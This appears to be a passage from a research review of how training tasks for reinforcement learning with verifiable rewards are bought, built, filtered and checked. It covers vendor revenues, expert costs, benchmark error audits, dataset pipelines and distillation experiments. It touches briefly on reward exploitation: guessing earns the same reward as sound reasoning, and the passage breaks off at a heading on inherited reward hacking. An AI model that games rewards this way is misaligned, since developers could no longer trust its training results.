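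Estimates for other companies conflict. Kourabi and Patel believed in January 2026 that Surge AI, a competitor, had annual revenue of close to $1 billion. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), another article on the Chinese trade, cites Forbes for about $1.2 billion as early as 2024. Barber and Denain repeat a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. They compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. The comparison shows that data is still a smaller expense than computing. It doesn't refute Mechanize's claim that spending on tasks and on their compute should rise together, because OpenAI's figure includes computing for many purposes besides RLVR.

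Chinese developers also buy from American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with these companies. Two entrepreneurs in the data business gave Forbes the number, which they said came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers all data labelling, with no separate amount for environments.

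The known sales account for only part of that sum. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Chinese laboratories provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and that AfterQuery, another American supplier, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Even if Mercor had earned its entire half-year revenue in that quarter, 2% would be about $12 million, or $49 million over a year. Other suppliers would then have to sell roughly $400 million to make up the difference, unless AfterQuery's Chinese sales are well above $50 million. Huxiu puts China's core budget for advanced training data at between one and two billion yuan, about $150 million to $300 million. The two estimates can't both be totals for the same market, so they most likely count different kinds of data. The American companies evidently expect more business. Osawa reports in *Mercor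 Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and wants Chinese model developers as clients.

The price a developer pays may have little to do with what the worker receives. Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that pay Chinese professionals 100 to 500 yuan ($15 to $74) for tasks that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which draws on reporting by Rest of World. Huxiu describes a worse case, in which a 5-million-yuan order passed through several subcontractors and the workers at the end earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only the first 5% of the delivery was careful work and the rest was padding, so a buyer who inspected only the beginning would have missed the problem.

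Some buyers now test a supplier's data by training with and without it, and they blacklist suppliers whose data does not help. Their results would answer the question that Mechanize leaves open, but buyers keep them private, and sellers publish only favourable ones. According to EconoTimes, Mercor reported that training Qwen3.5, a large open model, on 1,928 expert-made tasks raised its pass@1 on 480 separate tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. The result suggests that the tasks taught the model something, but it does not show whether spending the same money on more, cheaper tasks would have achieved more.

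### How long an expert needs

Erol and colleagues estimated what it costs to have a qualified person solve one question from each of several benchmarks, including AIME and GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions chosen to be hard to answer with a web search.

| Benchmark | Time per question | US hourly rate | Cost at US rates | Cost at Indian rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
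| AIME | about 12 minutes | $45–$100 | $9–$20 | $2.84–$4.55 |
| GPQA Diamond | about 35 minutes | $100 | $58 | $23–$29 |

Neither time was measured on experts. The AIME time is the contest's three hours divided by its 15 problems, although few contestants solve all 15. The GPQA time comes from skilled people outside the question's field, who had unrestricted web access, while the hourly rate is what specialists earned. Erol and colleagues also assume that the expert's answer is practically always right, but in GPQA's own tests, specialists in the relevant field agreed with the reference answer on only 65% of questions in the full set, or 74% if mistakes they later recognized are discounted. At 74% accuracy, a correct answer costs $78 instead of $58.

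These are costs of solving a question, and writing one takes longer. Task prices show roughly how much longer. If a supplier passes on two-thirds of the price, as Mercor does on average, and pays experts $100 an hour, a $200 task pays for 80 minutes of an expert's time and a $2,000 task pays for about 13 hours. Ten thousand of the $2,000 tasks would take about 133,000 hours. Huxiu reports that Handshake AI, another supplier, employs about 800 experts full-time, and a staff that size could work those hours in a little over four weeks. The estimate leaves out review and repair, but it supports the founder who said that experts were not the scarce part.

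Cheap tasks leave out an independent solution by a second specialist, which costs $58. That would be 29% of the price of a $200 task but only 3% of the price of a $2,000 one.

### How often expert-written answers are wrong

None of the interviews or company figures includes an error rate. Sellers have little reason to publish one, and the developers who measure it keep the result confidential. Audits of public benchmarks are the nearest substitute, and Humanity's Last Exam has had several. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the benchmark in 2025. It consists of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics, who competed for prizes. The organizers kept only questions that leading models had failed. They also told reviewers not to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

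The organizers ran their own audits on samples of 200 questions, asking students at leading American universities to solve them in full. Question authors, auditors and organizers then discussed the disputed answers. From this process, the organizers estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public set's answers. The margin of error for a sample of 200 is about five percentage points either way.

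FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, reported a higher figure in July 2025. It checked chemistry and biology questions without images, using an AI agent that searches research papers and review by human specialists. For 29% of the questions, published research directly contradicted the answer or the reasoning behind it. One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of this element at a time, and it may not be a gas. The organizers responded with another review of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated the disagreement at about 18%.

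*HLE-Verified* (2026) checked all 2,500 questions, using specialists and cross-checks by models. Only about a quarter passed unchanged. The reviewers repaired a little under half and left 689 unresolved. The questions that didn't pass did not necessarily have wrong answers, because a question could also fail for unclear wording, and "unresolved" means that the reviewers could not reach a conclusion. The estimates from 15% to 29% differ because they cover different subjects and use different criteria, such as conflict with a published paper or disagreement between two solvers.

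The rule that leading models had to fail each question probably raised the error rate. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong reference answer and models solve 80% of the sound ones. A model almost never matches a wrong answer, so nearly all the faulty questions pass the filter, while only a fifth of the sound ones do. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 faulty and 190 sound questions remain, and the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. A developer who orders RLVR tasks that the current policy rarely solves applies the same filter.

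Error rates in commercial tasks may be higher or lower than these. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam were competing to write questions that models would get wrong, whereas a supplier with a regular customer has a reputation to protect. But commercial contractors may be less qualified and more rushed. Auditors have also found many errors in BIRD, a set of database questions, and in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, even though experts were involved in both.

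Checking every answer is affordable by the standards of frontier training. At $58 each, independent solutions to 10,000 questions would cost $580,000, about 2% of the $24 million that Mechanize projects for compute. Interpreting the results is harder, because a disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong. If 15% of the reference answers are wrong and specialists solve 74% of the sound questions, the second solver will disagree with the reference answer on about 37% of all questions. The reference answer will be right in about three-fifths of those cases, so someone still has to decide which answer is correct in each one.

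## Dataset construction reports: filtering public problems and using stronger models

A developer who doesn't want to pay $200 or more per task can start from public problems. Exam papers, competition archives and web forums contain millions of them, many with answers. Most are unusable for RLVR as they stand. Researchers who turn them into training sets usually report how many problems they discarded and which steps they used a stronger model for.

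### Big-Math

Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for including a problem in *BIG-MATH*. It must have a single correct answer that a program can check. It must be open-ended, so that the policy can't earn the reward by guessing among a few options. Its answer must have a closed form, such as a number or a formula, which rules out proofs. They applied these conditions to three public collections. NuminaMath was by far the largest, and it includes Chinese school exams, olympiad problems, forum posts and Orca-Math, a set of simple word problems written by a language model.

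| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Three collections combined | 643,374 |
| After cleaning each source separately | 463,426 |
| After filtering all sources together | 204,112 |
| With rewritten multiple-choice questions added | 251,122 |

The first step removed 180,000 problems before the three conditions were applied. Most were near-copies of other problems or had solutions without exactly one boxed answer, which a program needs to identify the result. The general filters then flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 questions with several parts, 40,509 proofs and 27,952 problems that closely resembled another one. Some problems matched several filters, and not every match led to removal. For example, the filters flagged 9,714 of the 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, but 9,257 are in the final collection, presumably because one copy of each duplicate was kept.

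Albalak and colleagues deliberately made their filters strict. For each unwanted type of problem, they combined a text pattern with a judgement by the model Llama-3.1-70B. They read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged problems per round and revised the filter until it caught over 98% of the unwanted type. Such strict filters keep unwanted problems out of the dataset but also remove good ones. In Orca-Math, the text pattern for multi-part questions flagged about 14,000 more problems than the model did, and they expect that better filters could recover some of these.

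They also checked the answers they had extracted from sources themselves. They had the small model Llama-3.1-8B attempt each of these problems 64 times and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B attempt many of them five to eight times, and kept a problem if any attempt matched the stored answer. The small model alone produced about 30 million rollouts, nearly six times as many as DeepSeek used to train its first R1 model. This is still a weak test. If the stored answer is wrong and the small model has a 1% chance of producing it per attempt, it has a 47% chance of producing it at least once in 64 attempts. A correct answer that the model produces just as rarely has the same chance of passing.

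Filtering changed the mix of problems as well as their number. People wrote more than three-quarters of the original problems. But the filtering kept 54% of the Orca-Math problems, compared with 23% of the Chinese exam problems, 22% of the olympiad problems, and only 78 of the 4,070 problems in one American competition set. Language models wrote or reworded just over half of the final collection.

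Those rewritten questions were meant to recover some of the multiple-choice material. Llama-3.1-405B picked out the mathematical content of each question, rewrote it without options, judged whether the new version was complete and truly open-ended, and checked the result again. For example, a question about the sum of the prime factors of 2010, with five options, became a request for a single integer (77). A question asking which of two products was larger failed the judgement because a policy could still guess among "greater", "less" and "equal".

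The model approved 88,983 rewritten questions. Albalak and colleagues then removed those that neither Llama model could solve in a few attempts and those that the small one always solved, which left 48,698. The general filters reduced these to 47,010, so rewriting recovered about 40% of the multiple-choice questions. Albalak and colleagues could not tell whether an unsolved question was hard or had been damaged by the rewriting, and they discarded both kinds.

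### Stronger models as selectors

Big-Math used its models mainly to remove problems, while He, Liang and colleagues (2025) used stronger models in *DeepMath-103K* to rate, rewrite and answer them as well. They wanted questions that other datasets lacked, so they took most of them from Math StackExchange, a forum for mathematics questions, and added NuminaMath for variety, for a total of 2,869,000 raw questions.

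After removing benchmark questions, He and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of each problem six times and kept those with an average of at least 5 on a scale devised for competitions. GPT-4o also discarded questions without a checkable answer and rewrote conversational posts so that they asked for one number or expression. DeepSeek-R1 then solved each problem three times. A program extracted the final answers, and a problem was kept only if all three matched each other and the source's answer, where there was one. About 95,000 problems remained, or 3.3% of the raw questions. They added 8,000 easier problems from an existing dataset.

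The work took $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and 127,000 hours on Nvidia's H20 chips. That is $1.45 and 1.3 chip-hours for each of the 95,000 problems kept, including the processing of all the rejected ones. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the total would be about $4 per problem, a fiftieth of the price of the cheapest commissioned tasks. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because forum users wrote the questions for free and the figure excludes the researchers' salaries.

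In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept human answers and used stronger models to find and sort them. Their dataset, WebInstruct-Verified, covers physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects besides mathematics. They began with about five million entries collected from StackExchange and educational websites, returned to the original pages, and dropped every question without a clearly identifiable human-written answer. Gemini-1.5-Pro extracted about a million questions with short, checkable answers, and Gemini-2.0-Flash labelled each by subject, answer type and difficulty. They removed mathematics below university level because there was too much of it. They then had Gemini-2.0-Flash attempt each remaining question eight times. Discarding the questions it always got right as too easy, and those it always got wrong as probably faulty, left about 230,000.

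All three projects filtered problems using a model's attempts, but they favoured very different ones. The table gives the chance that a problem with a correct reference answer survives each test, if the attempts are independent. It leaves out the larger Llama model's attempts for Big-Math.

| Solver's success rate | Big-Math: at least one of 64 correct | DeepMath-103K: all three correct | WebInstruct-Verified: mixed results in eight |
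|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | under 0.001% | 15% |
| 20% | nearly 100% | 0.8% | 83% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 13% | 99% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 73% | 57% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 97% | 8% |

DeepMath-103K was meant to be a hard dataset, but its last filter removes nearly every problem that DeepSeek-R1 solves only occasionally. The remaining problems can still be hard for the much smaller models that He and colleagues trained. They are less suitable for training a model stronger than DeepSeek-R1, because that requires problems that DeepSeek-R1 usually fails to solve.

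### Why agreement does not prove an answer correct

Agreement among three solutions from one model is weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among three people who work separately. The people are probably right, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The model's solutions all come from the same training, so if it misreads a problem once, it will often misread it again.

Suppose DeepSeek-R1 answers each of 900 problems correctly 90% of the time, and its wrong answers vary. On each of another 100 problems, it is right 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Requiring three identical answers keeps about 656 of the first group, nearly all with the correct answer. From the second group, it keeps about one problem with the correct answer ($100 \times 0.2^3$) and 22 with the wrong one ($100 \times 0.6^3$). A spot check of the whole dataset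 would look reassuring because only about 3% of the answers are wrong, even though the error rate on the hard problems is about 96%.

The comparison with the source's own answer guards against this when a person worked out that answer independently. It doesn't help with forum posts without a final answer, and He and colleagues do not report how many problems had a final answer in the source.

Strict comparison also discards sound problems when it marks correct answers wrong. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, gives an example from Bespoke-Stratos, a dataset of model-written solutions. Its builders kept 25% of their mathematics solutions when fixed rules compared the answers and 73% when GPT-4o-mini did. Some of the additional solutions may have been wrong, but a study cited by Gupta and Joshi suggests that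 many rejections are mistakes. It gathered a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberate label noise, and 16.4% of them turned out to be correct. When ByteDance's researchers built DAPO-Math-17k, they avoided such mistakes by altering each question so that its answer was an integer.

### Golden Goose

The filters above discard proofs, explanations and discussions, which make up much of the best reasoning on the web. Golden Goose, a method by Lu and colleagues, turns such text into the fill-in-the-blank tasks introduced earlier. GPT-5 removes several consecutive steps of reasoning and writes at least ten wrong alternatives of similar length and style. The policy then has to pick the removed steps from nine options in random order.

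One example comes from a textbook explanation of why copper sulfate solution turns dark blue when ammonia is added. GPT-5 removed the equation in which ammonia takes a proton from water and produces hydroxide. The wrong options included an equation in which ammonia loses an electron. For untidy web pages, GPT-5 first extracted or summarized a useful passage, or returned nothing if it found none.

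Lu and colleagues also tried leaving the blank open and having a language model judge what the policy wrote. The small model they tested then failed every attempt on more than 83% of the mathematics tasks, largely because it ignored the blank and solved the problem from the beginning. When the tasks were multiple choice with only three options, most were too easy, because the model could eliminate the wrong options by finding their flaws. With nine options, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for over 70% of the tasks.

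That last figure is less informative than it seems. A policy that guesses at random among nine options is right one time in nine, and 16 guesses include both a success and a failure 85% of the time. Mixed results therefore don't show that a task is at the right level for the policy, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. Albalak and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Big-Math for this reason.

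Training experiments provide better evidence. Lu and colleagues took two models that had stopped improving on an older collection of 136,000 tasks and kept training them, either on the old tasks alone or on the old tasks plus some of the 700,000 new ones. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

| Model and subject | Old tasks only | New tasks added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | +0.63 | +2.71 |
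| 1.5 billion parameters, programming | +0.95 | +2.12 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, science | +0.13 | +3.48 |
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | −1.29 | +2.18 |
| 4 billion parameters, programming | +0.43 | +2.24 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | −1.52 | +2.40 |

Most of the benchmarks did not use multiple-choice questions, so the models learned more than how to eliminate options. The smaller model had the same computing budget in both runs, about 1,100 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The larger one trained for 270 further steps with the new tasks but only 156 without them, although its scores in two subjects were already falling. The runs show that fresh tasks help a model that has exhausted its old ones, but not whether filtered human problems would have helped as much. Lu and colleagues did compare the new tasks with program-generated puzzles, which worked well for mathematics but raised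 the smaller model's science score by only 0.62 points.

They also made 180,000 tasks from web pages about cybersecurity, a field with no public RLVR data. After 100 training steps, the larger model's average on three benchmarks rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from CTI-MCQ, a multiple-choice test, where its score rose by ten points. Its scores on the other two rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points. Practice with the format may explain part of this result, and they did not do a comparison run on other data.

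The method does not establish that the removed text was correct. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that solutions from the mathematics forum are occasionally incomplete. They judged GPT-5's questions from the forum, textbook and programming material good enough to use without further processing, but they published no error rate. A task is faulty if the forum user made a mistake in the removed steps or if one of GPT-5's "wrong" alternatives is also a valid way to fill the blank.

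### ProofVerifier

People can find such errors, but having them check every example would cancel the savings. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, sought a compromise while building data for a grader of mathematical proofs. Each example consisted of a problem, a proof and a verdict on whether the proof was correct.

Yang and colleagues generated proofs in many ways. A model might write a proof from scratch, reword an official solution, or fill in steps deleted from one. They call each combination of problem source, method and model a slice. DeepSeek-R1 then judged every proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash each judged it once. They kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed.

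People then audited each slice in three rounds, checking a total of about 2.5% of its proofs, with a minimum of 30. The models' verdicts had to match the human ones in at least 75% of cases in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. Yang and colleagues discarded the whole slice if it failed any round. They accepted 18 of the 30 slices, with an average match of 94.3%.

The 12 rejected slices are good evidence against relying on agreement alone, because every proof in them had five unanimous verdicts from three different models and the human auditors still disagreed with those verdicts too often. If the auditors were right, the 94.3% match in the accepted slices implies about 860 wrong verdicts among the 15,076 model-labelled examples. The true number may be somewhat higher, because a slice was more likely to pass if its sample happened to contain unusually few errors.

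Yang and colleagues report that the audits took under 100 hours, and estimate that labelling the whole dataset by hand would have taken at least 1,200, more than twelve times as long. However, 5,800 of the examples hardly needed labelling, since they were mostly official solutions, students' work that teachers had already marked, and deliberately worthless proofs. A model labelled the other 15,076 proofs. In a separate exercise, four undergraduates spent about 90 hours on 864 proofs, or about six minutes per proof, with two people labelling each proof and a third settling disagreements. At this rate, labelling the 15,076 proofs by hand would have taken about 1,570 hours, and at the faster rate that Yang and colleagues assumed, about 750. Labelling by hand would therefore have taken between seven and sixteen times as long as the audits.

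Training on the data raised the grader's accuracy on proofs labelled by people, from 71.6% to 76.8% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 72.5% to 82.4% for one with 32 billion. The smaller model still accepted about four in ten of the incorrect proofs. The variety of the data mattered a good deal. When Yang and colleagues trained the smaller model without the diverse ways of generating proofs, it scored 69.9%, lower than before training. That run also used only a third of the data, so quantity may account for some of the drop.

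### The cost of a label

For simple classification, a model can be hundreds of times cheaper than people. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle et al., 2026) compares ways of labelling German restaurant reviews, where the annotator marks, for example, that a sentence praises the food and criticizes the service. Three crowdworkers cost £0.41 (about $0.55) per sentence. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most $0.0025, while GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about $0.36, only about a third less than the crowdworkers.

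Those estimates assume about 10,000 tokens per sentence, nearly all of them instructions and examples that the model reads. A hard problem costs more because the model has to write a long solution, and GPT-5.2 Pro costs eight times as much per token written as per token read. If a solution takes 20,000 tokens, three solutions cost about $10 with GPT-5.2 Pro and less than two cents with a self-hosted model at the highest price that Donhauser and colleagues assume.

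| Label | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of one sentence | $0.0025 to $0.36 | $0.55 (three crowdworkers) |
| Answer to a competition problem | $0.02 to $10 (three solutions) | $9 to $20 (one solution, US rates) |
| Answer to a graduate-level science question | $0.02 to $10 (three solutions) | $58 (one solution, US rates) |

The human costs for the two kinds of hard problem come from the earlier estimates for AIME and GPQA Diamond. At Indian rates, a person can solve an AIME problem for less than $5, so the most expensive models are not always cheaper than a person. The cheapest models cost less than a person but fail more often on hard problems, and the builder then has to discard the problem or accept a wrong answer.

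To compare label quality, Donhauser and colleagues trained the same model on labels from a labelling model, crowdworkers and an expert, and tested it against experts' labels. On the simpler version of the task, it scored 84.9 with the labelling model's labels, 85.6 with the crowdworkers' and 86.4 with the expert's. On a harder version, where annotators also had to mark the exact words concerned, the scores were 66.2, 65.5 and 71.5. The labelling model's labels were less useful than the expert's even though they were far more consistent: on the harder version, agreement was 90 out of 100 across five runs of the model, compared with 72 between two experts.

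### What the builders leave out

The largest gap is the error rate of the finished dataset. Albalak and colleagues measured how well their filters recognize multiple-choice questions and proofs, but not how many of the 251,122 reference answers are wrong. He and colleagues examined some of their problems by hand and warn that a policy could guess the answers to a few, but they don't give a rate for wrong answers either. Independent solutions to 300 random problems at $58 each would cost $17,400, an eighth of what He and colleagues paid for GPT-4o. If one answer in ten were wrong, this sample would estimate the error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points, provided that someone resolved any disagreements between the new solutions and the reference answers. The sample should include additional hard problems, since errors are likely to be more common among them.

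Builders also report how many problems they have without subtracting those that other datasets contain. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examines 16 public collections of mathematics tasks, including Big-Math, DeepMath-103K and the mathematics part of Golden Goose. Together they contain 1,673,514 tasks but only 1,197,691 different problem texts, so 28% are repeats, not counting paraphrases. The collections overlap because they share sources. According to Zhang and colleagues, Open-Reasoner-Zero's 129,000 tasks include 72,000 drawn mainly from OpenR1-Math, whose problems came from NuminaMath, and Big-Math uses NuminaMath as well. A wrong answer in NuminaMath can therefore appear in several datasets, and it may look as though independent builders had confirmed it.

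The reports also don't establish which dataset is best for training. In the DeepMath-103K report, He and colleagues compare their models with finished models from other groups, which differ in training settings as well as data. The results are also mixed. Two models trained from the same small model scored 37.3% on AIME 2024 with DeepMath-103K and 42.3% with DeepScaleR, a dataset of 40,000 contest problems. On AIME 2025, they scored 30.8% and 29.6% respectively. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so both gaps are smaller than two problems. A fair test would train the same model in the same way on each dataset, several times. Long training times discourage this. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026), a single GRPO run took about three days for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and seven days for one with 8 billion.

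## Controlled comparisons: training on a stronger model's solutions

A developer can avoid such long runs by distilling worked solutions from a stronger model, the teacher, into a weaker one, the student. The teacher answers each prompt once or several times. A filter usually discards solutions whose final answer differs from the reference answer or whose code fails the tests. The student then trains on the rest by supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt $x$ and a solution made of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, training minimizes

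$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which falls as the student $\pi$ gives each of the teacher's tokens a higher probability. Correctness doesn't appear in this expression. A grader therefore checks each stored solution once, before training, or never. The signal is also denser, because the student learns from every token, whereas a rollout of 10,000 tokens in RLVR gets a single verdict.

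Filtering by final answer lets through solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) tested whether this matters, using multiple-choice questions about dates. Student models trained on solutions with correct final answers did 5 to 11% better than those trained on solutions whose reasoning people had approved. Requiring approved reasoning left fewer examples, which apparently hurt more than the better reasoning helped.

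In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Alibaba trained its smaller models first on teachers' answers and then with on-policy distillation. This method needs no grader either, but the teacher has to run throughout training, and the developer needs access to its token probabilities.

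### Distillation against reinforcement learning

In early 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* compared distillation with reinforcement learning for small models. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and trained a student of the same size on R1's outputs. The student scored higher on all four benchmarks, with 57.2% against 40.2% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. But R1 itself came from reinforcement learning on a 671-billion-parameter model, and the comparison did not count that training.

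Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, got a similar result with far less data. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 solve each one once, and trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the solutions. They kept every solution, including about 134 with wrong answers. The table combines their results with those of Guo and colleagues. All the models started from Qwen2.5-32B, and the scores are percentages.

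| Training | Data | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (Guo and colleagues) | 800,000 samples | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distillation (Hu and colleagues) | 920 solutions | 61.2 | 60.0 |
| RLVR (DAPO) | 17,000 tasks | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| RLVR (Guo and colleagues) | not given | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| RLVR (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 57,000 tasks | 41.9 | 57.7 |
| RLVR (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 8,000 tasks | 27.3 | 48.4 |
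| None | – | 16.8 | 34.9 |

Three of the RLVR models in the table were trained by other groups on different tasks and with different settings, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training method. The distilled model also wrote longer answers, averaging about 14,000 tokens on AIME 2024 compared with 1,200 to 10,200 for those three models, so each answer takes more compute to generate. On MATH-500, the DAPO model scored 68.0%, lower than the untrained model's 70.1%, possibly because the DAPO model's training tasks had only integer answers.

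*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from a better-controlled comparison, which used the same questions for both methods and tested several model families. In every case but one, reinforcement learning had a higher average score than distillation across three sets of mathematics problems.

Differences between the teachers probably explain much of the disagreement. R1 was far stronger than the students that Guo and Hu trained, and its solutions contained long stretches of trial and error that those students rarely produced. Javaheri and colleagues taught most of their students with a 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning in the same framework. Its solutions contained much less that a student couldn't discover through its own rollouts. Javaheri and colleagues also used easier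 benchmarks than AIME.

Javaheri and colleagues found that models with up to 3 billion parameters were more accurate when trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning than with either method alone. Distillation raised pass@k for large $k$ more than reinforcement learning did, even where it left pass@1 lower. This means the distilled student could solve more problems when given many attempts.

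An invented example shows why this helps. Model A solves half of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 30% of the time. A is more accurate, at 45% against 30%. But with 16 attempts per problem, A has both successes and failures on only about 41% of problems, compared with over 99% for B. B therefore gets a training signal from more than twice as many problems. Distillation tends to produce models like B, and later reinforcement learning can turn their occasional successes into regular ones.

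### Teachers, repeated solutions and filters

Most builders of distilled datasets chose a teacher and a filter by rule of thumb. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested these choices in more than 1,000 experiments. In each, they changed one step of the process, built a dataset of 31,600 examples, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on it. They then scored the trained model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

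QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although R1 is the stronger model. R1 scores 9 percentage points higher than QwQ-32B on one of the programming benchmarks and 23 points higher on one of the science benchmarks. But students trained on QwQ-32B's solutions to mathematics questions averaged 71.6% in mathematics, compared with 64.8% for students trained on R1's. With solutions to programming questions, QwQ-32B's students scored 29.5% and R1's scored 27.2%, while students of a third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 0.5%. A developer therefore can't rely on benchmark scores to choose a teacher, and should first train a small student on each candidate's solutions.

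With the dataset size fixed, student models trained on 16 solutions per question did about as well as those trained on one, although their datasets had only about one-sixteenth as many questions. On science questions without exact duplicates, the average score was 36.2% with 16 solutions per question and 35.0% with one, a difference not much larger than the measurement error. If this also held for questions that cost $200 or more each, distillation would need far fewer of them.

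Filtering out doubtful answers did not help. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 mathematics solutions, applied various filters, and kept 31,600 each time. A student trained on the solutions kept after a GPT model checked them scored 61.4% on mathematics, compared with 64.8% for a random half and 65.6% for all 63,200. One possible reason is that checking mostly removes hard problems, where the teacher makes more mistakes but the student learns the most from its reasoning. A wrong solution can also contain many sound steps for the student to copy. In RLVR, by contrast, a wrong reference answer directly rewards the wrong rollouts.

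Guha and colleagues then built a dataset of 1.2 million solutions with QwQ-32B as the teacher and no answer filter. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for the same-size student that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Across 12 benchmarks, it also beat Nemotron-Nano-8B, which was trained on 3.9 million examples and with reinforcement learning, by an average of 2.1 percentage points. They ran no reinforcement learning, so their advice may not suit a student that will later be trained with RLVR.

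### Guidance from 128 solutions

Worked solutions can also guide RLVR while it runs, which helps on tasks where every rollout fails. Earlier methods typically used thousands of solutions. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, used solutions to 128 problems, picked at random from a set of 46,000 mathematics problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining problems with ordinary GRPO, using only the reference answers.

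On the 128 problems, training raises the probability of the worked solution and lowers that of the model's own attempt. Let $r^+$ be the logarithm of how much more probable the worked solution has become since training began, and $r^-$ the same quantity for the attempt. The strength of both changes is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(r^+ - r^-)}},$$

where $\beta$ is a small constant. This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model comes to favour the worked solution. With $\beta = 0.01$, it has dropped to about 0.05 once $r^+$ exceeds $r^-$ by 300, which is a modest change per token in a solution of several thousand tokens. The fading keeps the model from simply memorizing 128 texts that it sees hundreds of times. $\beta$ also varies with the rollouts' success, so the worked solution can count for more on problems that the model can't yet solve.

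The method averaged 42.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.8% for plain RLVR. The score fell to 39.9% without the model's own attempts. It fell to 28.8% without the worked solutions, because the model then saw only negative examples on those problems and eventually broke down. With two other random samples of 128 problems, the method scored 41.3% and 41.2%, so its gain over plain RLVR ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Scores varied by about one point across repeated evaluations of the same model.

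Yan and colleagues also found that earlier studies had probably overstated the value of worked solutions. When they raised the learning rate of plain RLVR from 1×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁶, it matched a competing method that used the full set of solutions. Their tests cover only mathematics and mostly one small model. If the result holds more widely, a developer could commission the solutions from people. A specialist's answer to a graduate-level question costs $58, so 128 would cost about $7,400, though writing out the full reasoning would take longer.

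### Can a student pass its teacher?

DeepSeek's results don't show whether distillation can take a student past its teacher. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, and the best of its six students scored 72.6%. This fits the idea that a student can at best match the teacher it copies, but all six students were much smaller than R1, and their size alone could explain the gap.

Training only on a teacher's correct solutions could let a student exceed the teacher's average accuracy, because those solutions are better examples than the teacher's average attempt. If a teacher solves a problem in half its attempts, four attempts produce at least one correct solution 94% of the time. R1 solved 90.0% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts, about 10 percentage points more than its average score. However, the filtering experiments in *OpenThoughts* suggest that this gain is hard to achieve,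 and selection cannot supply solutions to problems that the teacher never solves.

Later reinforcement learning removes the limit in principle, because the reward depends on the reference answer and not on the teacher's solution. A student can therefore be rewarded for a method its teacher never used. The limit remains on tasks where the teacher also supplied the reference answer, since the grader will reject a student's correction of the teacher's mistake. Guo and colleagues trained their six students without reinforcement learning but expected it to improve them substantially. They also thought that exceeding human ability might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

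### Inherited reward hacking

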